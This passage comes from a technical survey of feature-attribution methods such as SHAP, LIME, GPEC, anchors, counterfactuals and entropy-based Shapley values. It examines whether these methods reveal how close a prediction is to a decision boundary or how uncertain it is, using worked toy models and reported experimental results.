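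On real data, a local reference can reverse the sign of an attribution. For an unusually hot day in a dataset of bicycle rentals, SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative one. Rentals rose with temperature over the whole dataset (a correlation of 0.47), but among days of about the same temperature the correlation was −0.08. This agrees with the negative attribution, but such a small correlation is weak support for it.

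A simpler local explanation fits a linear model to the neighbourhood and uses its weights as attributions. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found this misleading just to the left of the jump. For $x_1$ between −0.4 and 0, the linear fit gave $x_2$ a positive weight, even though $x_2$ lowers the output whenever $x_1$ is negative. Such an input has neighbours on both sides of the jump. The output rises by 2 per unit of $x_2^2$ on the right and falls by 1 on the left, so the weight turns positive once more than a third of the weighted neighbours are on the right. Neighbourhood SHAP avoids this because half of its comparisons keep $x_1$ at its actual value. At $x_1 = -0.1$ and a bandwidth of 0.5, it gives $x_2$ an attribution of −0.30.

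### Impossibility theorems

The jump is a single invented model, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP need not do better on others. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete methods obey the sum rule. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, the method gives each feature the attribution its function would get alone.

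The theorems concern what the model does when one feature moves within a chosen distance of its current value. They need two assumptions:

- The reference distribution must include some values outside that interval. One training example is enough.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain any behaviour of interest inside the interval, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this condition.

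Under these assumptions, for any behaviour inside the interval and any number, some model in the class behaves that way near the input and has that number as the feature's attribution.

The case of a single feature shows why, because the sum rule makes the attribution equal to the output minus the average output over the references. Suppose the input is 0.1, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and the references are uniform between −1 and 1, so that a fifth of them fall inside the interval. Suppose also that the model gives a probability of 0.9 everywhere in the interval. The attribution is 0 if the model's probability also averages 0.9 over the other references, but 0.64 if it averages 0.1 over them, even though the model behaves identically near the input in both cases.

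The construction also works in reverse. Another model can give 0.9 at the input but drop below one half before the end of the interval, and one can adjust its outputs elsewhere so that its attribution equals the first model's. The two models then have the same attribution and the same probability at the input, but only one has a boundary within the interval. Reporting the probability beside the attribution would therefore not show which model has the closer boundary.

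Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attributions to decide between two kinds of nearby behaviour, such as "the class changes within the interval" and "it does not". The test's sensitivity is how often it detects the first kind and its specificity is how often it recognises the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

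which is no better than tossing a coin. Plain gradients escape the theorem because they use no distant references. For a small enough interval, they show perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a feature, although they can't locate a boundary farther away.

A worst case over all possible models may be a poor guide to the models people actually train. For a linear model, for example, dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives the coefficient, so the attributions are enough to recover the model's behaviour exactly. However, the paper also has results on average performance, including one for models of the form $ax^n - x$, which are too simple for the main theorem to apply. When $a$ is drawn at random, and for certain reference distributions, the attribution at $x = 1$ and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time.

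The experiments are more relevant to practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether attributions could predict if raising or lowering it gave the higher output, and if moving it had much effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

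The image results are limited because each feature was a single pixel, and few people would use an explanation to ask about one pixel. The version of LIME tested was also a linear fit to random points close to the input, without the bins, so its better scores don't carry over to the standard tabular version. Even so, the tabular results count against using SHAP values to infer a model's nearby behaviour.

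To learn whether a small change in a feature matters, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making many small changes and looking at the model's outputs directly. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

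### Features that matter only on the other side

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) describe a related problem, where features that play no part in a prediction still receive attributions. One of their models has six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. It outputs $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6 \le 0$ and $x_3 + x_4$ when $x_6 > 0$.

When $x_6$ is negative, the model uses only $x_1$ and $x_2$. But while $x_6$ is still unknown in the Shapley calculation, it has an even chance of being positive, so $x_3$ affects the expected output. Averaging over the feature orders gives $x_1$ an attribution of $\tfrac{3}{4}x_1$ and $x_3$ an attribution of $\tfrac{1}{4}x_3$. If $x_1$ is 0.2 and $x_3$ is 0.8, $x_3$ gets 0.20 even though the model doesn't use it for this input, and $x_1$ gets 0.15.

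The attribution of $x_3$ is the same at $x_6 = -0.01$ as at $x_6 = -0.9$, so it carries no information about how near the other regime is. At most, the presence of $x_3$ in the explanation may hint that another regime exists.

Amoukou and Brunel treat any attribution to $x_3$ as an error. It is one if the explanation is supposed to describe how the model behaves around this input, but not if the explanation is for someone who does not yet know $x_6$, because $x_3$ would matter to them.

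They tested how often the features with the largest attributions were the ones the model had used. For this model, SHAP identified 41% of them and LIME 53%. The SHAP figure is surprisingly low, since the exact formulas above imply about 80% when $x_6$ is left out, as it was in their test. Something in the set-up other than the principle probably contributed to the low score.

R-LOCO, the paper's own method, scored 97%. It measures how much worse the predictions become without each feature, groups inputs for which these losses are similar, and gives every member of a group the group's average losses as its explanation. R-LOCO is better at finding the features in use, but by design its explanations don't show distance from the boundary, because an input right beside the boundary gets the same explanation as one deep inside the region. The grouping can also fail. If the output is $x_2$ when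 $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative, the squared losses are identical on both sides, and the method can't separate the two sides unless it also records signs.

### Searching for the boundary

Other methods find the boundary first and build the explanation from it. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts with 150 random points close to the input. It pushes each point across the boundary with an adversarial attack, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. A second attack pushes the point back, which gives a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary. The explanation is the set of coefficients, one per feature, from a logistic regression fitted to all the pairs.

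Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE with LIME and three of its variants on 18 neural networks trained on tabular data. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's nearby probabilities that the simple model reproduces. With the best of four attacks, ABLE averaged 0.91, while LIME averaged 0.50. One version of ABLE scored highest on 16 of the 18 networks. The comparison is not quite fair, because they tested each method on points from its own kind of neighbourhood.

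ABLE's coefficients describe the boundary's orientation but not how far the points had to move to reach it, although the attacks produce that information. In a linear model, ABLE should therefore give much the same coefficients for a borderline applicant and a very safe one. The regression is also fitted only to class labels. Two models with the same boundary could give the input 52% and 99%, and ABLE would find essentially the same pairs for both.

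*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) proposes two methods based on the point nearest the input where the class changes. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at that point instead of at the input. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses the point as its baseline and adds up gradients from there to the input.

The gradient at the input may not be enough, because many neural networks are linear within small regions and the gradient describes only the region that contains the input. If the nearest boundary is in a different region, the gradient may point towards the extension of some other boundary. The error is provably at most the distance to the boundary multiplied by a constant that bounds how quickly the gradient changes. The ordinary gradient therefore describes the boundary most reliably when the boundary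 is close.

The saliency map contains no distance, but Boundary-based Integrated Gradients does. If one applies it to log-odds, the attributions sum to the log-odds of the prediction, as they do with any baseline on the boundary. For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$ and log-odds $z$, the attributions are

$$\phi_i = z\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

In the invented loan model, applicants A and C both had log-odds of 0.1 and B had 2.5. If that model is linear, B's attributions are 25 times as large as A's, so their sizes show that A is near the boundary. But A and C now have identical attributions. The method hides the conflict between A's strong income and A's debt and missed payments, because every attribution has the same sign and the proportions are the same for every applicant.

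Wang and colleagues explain the raw score of the predicted class, so the attributions sum to the rise in that score from the boundary point to the input, which need not equal the log-odds. Finding the exact nearest boundary point is computationally infeasible for large networks, so they run several attacks and keep the closest point found, though the true boundary may be nearer.

A test on 1,500 photographs measured how much of the total attribution fell inside the labelled object's bounding box. On a standard network, the share was 54% for Boundary-based Integrated Gradients and 50% for ordinary Integrated Gradients. This is evidence that the heatmaps concentrate on the right part of the image, but the test did not examine whether they show how close the image is to another class.

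### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed version of the input that the model puts in a different class, usually the closest one the method can find. The size of the change indicates how far the input is from the boundary. For example, an applicant might learn that the model would have refused the loan if their income had been £2,000 lower.

If each extra £10,000 of income again adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the loan model, applicants A and C are each £2,000 from the boundary and applicant B is £50,000 from it. The counterfactual on income therefore shows that A's approval is much closer to a refusal than B's, but it does not distinguish A's conflicting evidence from C's weak evidence.

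It is tempting to conclude that the model is unsure whenever a small change would flip the class. This works for A and B because both distances come from one linear model and one feature. More generally, the shortest straight-line distance to the boundary of a linear model is

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|z|}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}},$$

the size of the log-odds divided by the overall steepness of the model. A short distance can mean that the log-odds are close to zero or that the model is steep, like the classifier with log-odds of $30x$.

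A model with many features can be steep overall even if each feature has little effect. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and each pixel has a coefficient of 0.01. A prediction of 99.9% has log-odds of about 6.9, so lowering every pixel by just under 0.07 would bring the prediction to the boundary. The new image might look almost the same to a person, even though the model's original probability indicated little doubt.

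The distance to the boundary also depends on the units. Measuring a counterfactual that changes several features requires deciding, for example, how many pounds of income are as large a change as one missed payment. Researchers often measure every feature in standard deviations, but these depend on the population. Categories are even harder to compare. Khadka and colleagues converted their data into numbers with tools that can give each category an arbitrary integer. With such a code, category 2 counts as closer to 3 than to 7 even if the order means nothing, and this affects which change is smallest.

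Many counterfactual methods let the user rule out changes that a person can't make, such as becoming younger. The distance to the boundary then depends on which features can change. An applicant with log-odds of −0.1, or a 47.5% probability of approval, might need £2,000 more income to reach the boundary. If income can't change but each year in the job adds 0.05 to the log-odds, the applicant needs two more years in the job instead. If the applicant can't change any feature the model uses, there is no counterfactual, even though the probability of approval is still 47.5%.

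### Anchors

An anchor, another type of local explanation from the inventors of LIME, is a rule, such as "income above £60,000 and no missed payments", under which the model almost always makes the same prediction whatever the other features are. Typically, the prediction must hold for 95% of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule. Near a boundary, the rule might need more conditions or narrower ranges to exclude inputs from the other class, so a long, narrow rule could be a sign that the boundary is close.

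An anchor is an unreliable guide to how far an input is from the boundary. Suppose two features are each uniform between −1 and 1, and the model predicts the first class when their sum is positive. The rule "if the first feature is at least 0.8, predict the first class" matches the model on 95% of the inputs it covers. Those inputs include (0.9, 0.9), which is far from the boundary, and (0.8, −0.75), which is almost on it. Both can have this same short anchor, because the 95% is an average over all the inputs the rule covers.

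The input (0.025, 0.025) is as close to the boundary, since its features also sum to 0.05. No rule on one feature reaches 95% for it, but the rule "both features are at least 0.025" is always right. This anchor is longer but covers more of the inputs, about 24% compared with 10% for the shorter one. Rules must become narrow when the class occupies a thin diagonal strip, because each condition limits only one feature, so a rule can only describe a box.

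Work on LUX, another rule-based explainer, gives some support to the idea that rules near a boundary need extra conditions. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, looked for neighbouring inputs whose rules cover some of the same cases but predict different classes. Where they found such a conflict, they added a condition to the rule that was too general, to separate the disputed cases. This reduced their measure of contradiction by only about 11% on average.

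### When closeness is still a reason for doubt

A nearby boundary can matter if the input itself is uncertain, even though it does not show that the model is unsure. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's fitness from several measurements, including weight, which varies during the day and may be measured on unreliable scales.

The steep classifier gives 95% at $x = 0.1$. If the measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and nothing else is known about the true value, there is about a 16% chance that the true value is below zero, where the model would choose the other class. The 95% does not account for this uncertainty because the model treats the measurement as exact, and neither does an ordinary SHAP value computed from the same measurement. A counterfactual shows that a change of 0.1 is enough to reach the boundary,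 but the reader still needs to know the size of the measurement error to judge whether such a change is likely.

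## Why explanations can be unstable near a boundary, and what stability shows

Close to a boundary, a small change in the input can change both the predicted class and the explanation. However, an unstable explanation does not necessarily mean that the prediction is uncertain, because explanations can also vary when the class probabilities are far from even. The explainer may use random samples, the model may behave differently at neighbouring inputs, or a retrained model may rely on different features.

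### Random sampling

LIME and most SHAP software rely on random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different attributions. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, ran several explainers repeatedly on a dataset for predicting diabetes from eight measurements, such as glucose and age. The attributions' standard deviation between runs averaged 0.014 for LIME and 0.011 for KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP. Attributions for important features were no steadier than the rest. The correlation between a feature's attribution and its variation was 0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on a synthetic dataset with 100 features.

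Sampling noise is not always worse near the boundary. In the invented loan model, income adds 2.0 to the log-odds of applicants A and B whatever their other features are, so sampling feature orders causes no noise on that scale. On the probability scale, with the single reference applicant, income's contribution depends on which features come before it. Its standard deviation across orders is 0.032 for A (probability 52.5%) and 0.073 for B (probability 92.4%). An estimate from 100 random orders would have a standard error of about 0.003 for A and 0.007 for B. B's explanation is noisier, even though its prediction is more confident, because income adds much less to B's probability when it comes late in the order.

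More samples reduce this noise but can't correct a poor fit. A LIME explanation based on millions of copies may be almost identical on every run and still misdescribe a curved model. Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, point out that the simple model fitted around an input usually has the wrong form, which adds error. They refit the simple model to many random subsets of the nearby data and use the spread of the results as an uncertainty interval. In simulations, these intervals balanced narrowness and correctness better than those from standard regression formulas, which assume that the simple model has the right form.

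### Bent boundaries and GPEC

Explanations can also vary between neighbouring inputs even when the explainer uses no random samples. Hill and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and receive the same prediction. The boundary near them is so irregular that each patient's gradient has a different top feature. With a smoother boundary, the two explanations are more alike.

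Their method, GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation Uncertainty), estimates how much the explanations of some inputs reveal about the explanation of another. It starts by sampling points on the decision boundary. For each pair of points $m$ and $m'$, it estimates the geodesic distance $d_{geo}$, which is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the boundary. On a straight boundary, this equals the ordinary distance. On a bent one, it is longer. GPEC then converts the distance into a similarity,

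$$k_{EG}(m, m') = \exp\left[-\lambda\, d_{geo}(m, m')\right],$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the similarity falls.

The inputs being explained usually aren't on the boundary, so GPEC links each input $x$ to the boundary points around it. Each boundary point $m$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-\rho\lVert x-m\rVert^2)$, where $\rho$ controls how strongly the nearest points dominate, and the weights for each input sum to 1. The similarity function, or kernel, $k(x,x')$ is the average similarity between the boundary points of $x$ and those of $x'$ under these weights.

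The last step uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function at a new input from its values at similar inputs and attaches a variance to each prediction. Here the unknown function is the explanation. For a new input $x^*$, the variance of a feature's attribution is

$$V(x^*) = k(x^*,x^*) - k_*^{\top}\left(K+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}k_*.$$

$K$ contains the similarities among the inputs that already have explanations, and $k_*$ contains their similarities to $x^*$. The term $\sigma^2$ is the explainer's sampling noise, which GPEC takes from the explainer or estimates by rerunning it. (For an explainer without randomness, it is zero.)

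A case with only one existing explanation shows the effect of the two parts. If each input's similarity to itself is 1, the formula becomes $V = 1 - k^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. With a similarity of $k = 0.9$ and no noise, the variance is 0.19. If a more irregular boundary lowers the similarity to 0.5, the variance rises to 0.75. If the similarity stays at 0.9 but the noise is $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, the variance is about 0.33.

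The formula does not include the class probability at $x^*$, either directly or through the kernel. Suppose the boundary is straight and an input moves directly away from it. Its squared distance from every boundary point rises by the same amount, so all its weights shrink by the same factor, and rescaling them to sum to 1 cancels the change. The boundary part of GPEC's uncertainty therefore stays the same as the input's class probability rises from 50% to 99%.

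Hill and colleagues prove that if a boundary made of flat pieces becomes more complex because part of one piece is bent, the similarity between any two inputs falls. (The paper's abstract contradicts the theorem by stating that similarity increases with complexity.) The theorem compares a flat-sided boundary with a bent version of itself, so it does not rank two curved boundaries. It also does not guarantee a higher variance on its own, because the first term in the variance formula is an input's similarity to itself, which falls too.

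The experiments give more direct evidence that GPEC responds to complexity. On an artificial boundary that oscillates rapidly in the middle and flattens at the sides, GPEC's uncertainty was highest in the middle, while rival methods did not pick out that region. Hill and colleagues also trained models with increasingly strong regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler models. The table gives the average uncertainty under the weakest and strongest penalties. BayesSHAP, the comparison method, is a version of SHAP that estimates its own sampling error.

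| Dataset | GPEC, weakest to strongest penalty | BayesSHAP, weakest to strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 1.573 to 1.158 | 0.037 to 0.037 |
| Online Shoppers | 0.209 to 0.092 | 0.031 to 0.031 |
| German Credit | 2.665 to 0.250 | 0.019 to 0.018 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.236 to 0.078 | 0.025 to 0.008 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.378 to 0.063 | 0.030 to 0.007 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 0.029 to 0.028 | too costly to run |

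GPEC's uncertainty estimates fell on every dataset, though barely on the photographs. BayesSHAP's estimates hardly changed on the three tabular datasets but fell on digits and clothing, so the simpler networks may also have been easier to explain by sampling. Once trained, GPEC took 0.11 seconds for 100 Census inputs, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP, although the 0.11 seconds excludes the time needed to sample the boundary. These tests support GPEC as a measure of boundary complexity, but a complex boundary near an input does not mean that the model is unsure of the input's class.

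### Retrained models

Retraining a model with a different random start or a different sample of the data gives a slightly different model. Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, did this repeatedly for boosted trees and neural networks, using three datasets. One was Adult, a set of census records for predicting income. They counted an input as uncertain if the models' average probability was unusually close to even or if their probabilities were unusually spread out. (They call these inputs "out-of-distribution", although such inputs need not be unlike the training data.)

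On the Adult dataset, the variance of TreeSHAP values between boosted-tree models was about 5.5 times as high for uncertain inputs as for other inputs. For Integrated Gradients on neural networks, it was 2.3 times as high. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the input, showed no increase.

The sum rule explains part of this result. If several models have similar baselines but give an input different probabilities, their attributions must have different sums, so at least some attributions must vary. An increase in variation for inputs whose average probability was near 50% would be more informative, but the main comparison combines these inputs with those on which the models disagreed.

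Averaging the models' predictions hides their disagreement. Shaikhina and colleagues prove that the SHAP values of such an ensemble are the averages of the individual models' SHAP values. Suppose two models both predict 52% for an applicant, against a baseline of 27%, but one attributes the whole increase to income and the other attributes it all to debt. The ensemble's explanation attributes 12.5 percentage points to each feature. This looks like a case of weak evidence, although each model relies on one strong feature.

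Retraining a model can also change the explanation of a confident prediction. When two features are highly correlated, a model can use either one with little effect on its predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) surveys this problem in 77 public datasets, ranking features by their average absolute SHAP value. In 52 of the datasets, features swapped places at a rate above 10%. This instability appeared in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the others. These rankings cover whole datasets, so they do not show which individual explanations are unstable, but the correlation that causes the instability is unrelated to a decision boundary.

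Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, treat the trained model as an estimate of an unknown best model and construct intervals meant to contain the best model's explanation. One of their methods, conformal explanation intervals, is based on conformal prediction, which sets a margin of error by ranking the errors made on cases with known answers. The best model's explanation is never known for real data, so they create artificial cases:

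1. Draw a model at random from a prior, which specifies how plausible each model is before seeing the data.
2. Use the drawn model to generate new labels for the real inputs, then train a second model on those labels.
3. Explain both models and record the distance between the two explanations.
4. Repeat this, for example 100 times. For a 95% interval, the 96th smallest distance is the margin of error around the original explanation.

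The test used regression problems with 100 examples and three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. The method's intervals contained the true explanation 96% of the time. A naive interval, based on the spread of 100 refitted models, contained it only 51% of the time and was about a quarter as wide. Retrained models can therefore produce similar explanations that are far from the best model's. The conformal guarantee holds on average over models drawn from the prior. When the prior had the wrong mean, coverage rose to 99% and the intervals became slightly wider than necessary.

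More training data makes the intervals narrower. For images of handwritten digits, the uncertainty was negligible with 10,000 examples. But the class can remain uncertain even when the explanation is precise. With data from enough patients, researchers can estimate the best model's coefficients almost exactly, even though some symptoms still fit flu and a cold equally well.

### Stable instances

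Madaan and colleagues also studied how LIME's sampling noise varies from input to input. They ran LIME repeatedly on 1,000 inputs from each of their two datasets and measured how consistently it ranked the features. Many inputs, which they called "stable instances", had almost no variation in their rankings, while most of the others clustered around a distinctly higher level.

To find out what made an input stable, researchers searched for the boundary points closest to it. In about 94% of cases, LIME's explanation varied less at the input than at its nearest boundary point, which suggests that sampling noise tends to be higher on the boundary.

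However, their rule for finding stable instances uses more than the distance to the boundary. They observed that explanations were often unstable when several boundary points were about equally close, because each run of LIME picks up a different mix of them. The rule calls an input stable if its second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% farther away than its nearest. They report that 89.2% of the inputs the rule selected were stable and that it found 95.1% of the stable inputs. The corresponding averages across the four sets of results in their table are about 92% and 91%, but the rule does well by either pair of figures.

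The rule depends on how the search picks boundary points. A straight boundary has only one nearest point, but the points beside it are almost as close. On the diabetes data, the search found an average of 3.67 points within 5% of the nearest distance for logistic regression, which has a straight boundary, and 29.8 for a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Across five types of model, this count had a correlation of 0.84 with LIME's average instability.

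Madaan and colleagues also reduced the noise by using the slope of the boundary at its nearest point to decide how widely LIME varies each feature when sampling. On the diabetes data, this roughly halved the variation in rankings, from 0.176 to 0.087. The classifier and its probabilities were unchanged, so the instability they removed could not have been the classifier's uncertainty.

### Stable at 52%, unstable at 99%

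A small invented model shows how far stability and confidence can diverge. Let the log-odds be

$$z = 5 - 5\max(|x_1|, |x_2|).$$

The boundary is a square whose sides are one unit from the centre. The model is most confident at the centre, where the probability is 99.3%.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability | Gradient of the log-odds | Distance to the two nearest sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.05) | 99.1% | (−5, 0) | 0.94 and 0.95 |
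| (0.05, 0.06) | 99.1% | (0, −5) | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| (0.98, 0) | 52.5% | (−5, 0) | 0.02 and 1.00 |

The two inputs near the centre are almost identical and have the same high probability, but the gradient gives all the importance to $x_1$ for one and to $x_2$ for the other. The near-boundary case has the same gradient as all its close neighbours. If we count the nearest point on each side of the square, (0.98, 0) is stable under the 5% rule and both confident inputs are unstable.

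An ordinary model can give a stable explanation even where its prediction is evenly split. If the log-odds are linear, the boundary is straight and the gradient of the log-odds is the coefficients, as Ahn and colleagues note, so the gradient is the same at a predicted probability of 50% as at 99%.

"Stability" can also refer to the prediction rather than the attributions. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines "soft stability" as the share of perturbations up to a chosen size that preserve the prediction. A point can be stable in one sense but not the other. Moving from (0.98, 0) to (1.01, 0) changes the predicted class but leaves the gradient the same.

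### Measured correlations

These examples show that instability and predictive uncertainty can diverge, but not how often they do in practice. In their 2025 work on aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, Zhu and colleagues compared instability with three estimates of aleatoric uncertainty on ten tabular datasets. To measure instability, they took 30 points within a distance of 0.1 of each test input and recorded the largest change in SHAP values relative to the change in the input.

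The 30 rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.68, with a median of about 0.27, and 27 of them were positive. Leaving out the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised some correlations considerably. One rose from −0.31 to 0.52 on a wine dataset, but another fell from 0.36 to 0.07 on breast cancer data.

Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds can produce a positive correlation even when the boundary is straight. In a one-feature model with linear log-odds, the SHAP value of the probability changes about 25 times as fast at a predicted probability of 50% as at 99%, because its rate of change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, the same factor that enlarges probability gradients near the boundary. The SHAP value of the log-odds changes at the same rate in both places.

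Later work on tree models shows a stronger link. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much SHAP values could change if a few training examples with unknown labels were added. Each leaf, or endpoint, of a decision tree gives a probability equal to the share of its training examples that belong to the class. If 20 of a leaf's 60 examples belong to the class, one more example would change the share from 20/60 to either 20/61 or 21/61. The method adds two such examples to each tree, where they would change the attribution most, and reports the resulting range for each feature.

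On four datasets, they compared the average width of these ranges with the gap between a random forest's two class probabilities. The rank correlations were −0.74 for diabetes, −0.46 for breast cancer, −0.65 for ionosphere (radar signals) and −0.72 for mortality. Attributions tended to be less certain when the class probabilities were closer to even. But one ranking accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the other for diabetes, and about 21% for breast cancer.

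The ranges may widen near the boundary for a reason specific to trees. One extra example gives a leaf with $N$ examples a range of width $1/(N+1)$, however evenly its classes are split, so the width is 1/61 for a leaf with 60 examples and 1/6 for a leaf with 5. Splitting a leaf further gains nothing once all its examples belong to one class, so confident regions may have large leaves, while mixed regions are divided into smaller ones. The ranges would then be wider near the boundary because each leaf there has fewer examples, and other kinds of model may not show the same pattern.

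The 2026 paper also compared the ranges with the variation in SHAP values across 100 retrained models. For random forests, the rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.92. The comparison ranked features within each explanation, so it shows that the ranges can identify which attributions in an explanation are likely to change. It doesn't show that they can identify which predictions have the least stable explanations.

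A wide range also doesn't always make the explanation ambiguous. For one patient, a decision tree's attributions ranged in size from 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index, so either feature could be the more important. For another patient, the range for glucose was almost four times as wide, from 0.334 to 0.365, but no other feature had an attribution close to that size.

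Even where the correlation is strong, instability is a poor substitute for the class probabilities. In the random forest study, the gap between the two probabilities came from the model's output, so anyone who can run the model can get it without computing an explanation.

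## Attributing the uncertainty itself

Instability is an indirect sign of uncertainty. Some researchers instead attribute a measure of uncertainty directly, in place of a class probability. For loan applicant A, whose predicted probability of approval is 52.5%, the explanation then covers why the prediction is uncertain rather than why the model predicts approval.

### Entropy

The usual measure is entropy. For class probabilities $p_k$, it is

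$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

measured in bits. With two classes at 0.5 each, both terms are 0.5 × 1, so the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. At 0.92 and 0.08, the terms are 0.92 × 0.120 and 0.08 × 3.644, which add up to 0.40 bits. Swapping the two probabilities changes nothing, because entropy does not record which class is ahead.

With two classes, entropy always falls as confidence rises, but with three, a near tie between the top two classes can have lower entropy than a prediction further from the boundary. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have an entropy of 1.07 bits, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 have 1.50. An explanation of entropy therefore explains closeness to the boundary only when there are two classes.

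Entropy can also separate two kinds of uncertainty if there are several models to compare. If two models both give a class a probability of 0.5, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each model's own prediction. If one model gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the models' own entropies average only 0.29 bits. By the usual convention, those 0.29 bits are aleatoric uncertainty, and the remaining 0.71 bits, which come from the models' disagreement, are epistemic.

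### Shapley values of entropy

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) begins with an outcome that is normally distributed with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. An ordinary Shapley explanation of the predicted mean credits only $X$, although $Z$ determines how far the outcome is likely to stray from the prediction. The paper's remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function $v(S)$, the quantity that features raise or lower as they become known.

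They compare several value functions. The table applies three of them to the earlier fraud detector, which has a baseline of 1% and gives one payment a 50% probability of fraud.

| Value of a group of known features | What the attributions sum to | Total for the payment, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the full prediction (minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence) | Divergence of the full prediction from the baseline | +2.33 |
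| Entropy of the prediction from those features alone | Entropy of the full prediction minus entropy of the baseline | +0.92 |
| Average entropy of full predictions for inputs with those feature values | Entropy of the full prediction minus the average entropy over all inputs | +0.92 to +1.00 |

The divergence in the first row measures how much the features have changed the model's view. It is large here because the payment's features are highly informative, yet they have taken the model from near certainty to an even split. Only the entropy games register that as a rise in uncertainty. (The paper also defines an "information gain" game, which is the entropy game with its signs reversed.)

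The second-to-last row uses the entropy of the average probability, and the last row uses the average of the entropies. If half the population gets 1% and the other half 99%, the average probability is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but the average entropy is only 0.08 bits. For an input at 50%, the attributions therefore sum to zero in the first game and to 0.92 in the second. Watson and colleagues use the average entropy in all their experiments, since it needs only the entropy of complete inputs. A positive attribution then means that the feature makes this prediction more uncertain than the average prediction, and a negative one means that it makes it less uncertain, whichever class the feature favours.

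The signs of entropy attributions are easy to misread, as the loan model shows. The table gives the attributions for applicants A and C, again using a single reference applicant with log-odds of −1.0 and entropy of 0.840 bits.

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Debt | Missed payments | Sum | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.224 | +0.018 | −0.045 | −0.039 | +0.158 | 0.998 |
| C | +0.058 | +0.043 | +0.043 | +0.014 | +0.158 | 0.998 |

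A's debt has a negative attribution for entropy, even though it makes the model less certain in its actual prediction for A. Without debt's contribution to that prediction, the entropy would fall to 0.917. The attribution is negative because the model already leans towards refusing the reference applicant, and adding A's debt strengthens that lean in many of the orders the Shapley value averages over.

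Income poses a different problem, because adding it alone to the reference applicant moves the log-odds from −1 to +1, which reverses the predicted class but leaves the entropy unchanged. Watson and colleagues prove that an informative feature has exactly zero effect only in a vanishingly small set of distributions, but they warn that near-cancellations may be common in finite samples.

Their experiments mostly test whether the attributions find features that ought to matter:

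- On pairs of similar handwritten digits, the upper loop of a 9 reduced epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle and small lower loop of an 8 increased it. The aleatoric maps were more mixed. This was a visual check with no score.
- In a film review with high entropy, the attributions picked out the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained", which is a conflict case in plain English.
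- On four tabular datasets, the researchers added noise to one feature of the test data. That feature received large attributions, some positive and some negative, so a corrupted measurement can also make a model more confident.
- In a simulated regression, five features controlled the outcome's average and five others its variance. The attributions for variance clustered around zero for the features that controlled only the average. With half of all feature values missing, the method still ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one about 68% of the time.

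The simulation is the strongest of these tests because the right answer is known. But it differs from two-class classification, where the average and variance both depend on the same probability, so any feature that changes the prediction can also change the uncertainty.

### Several outputs at once

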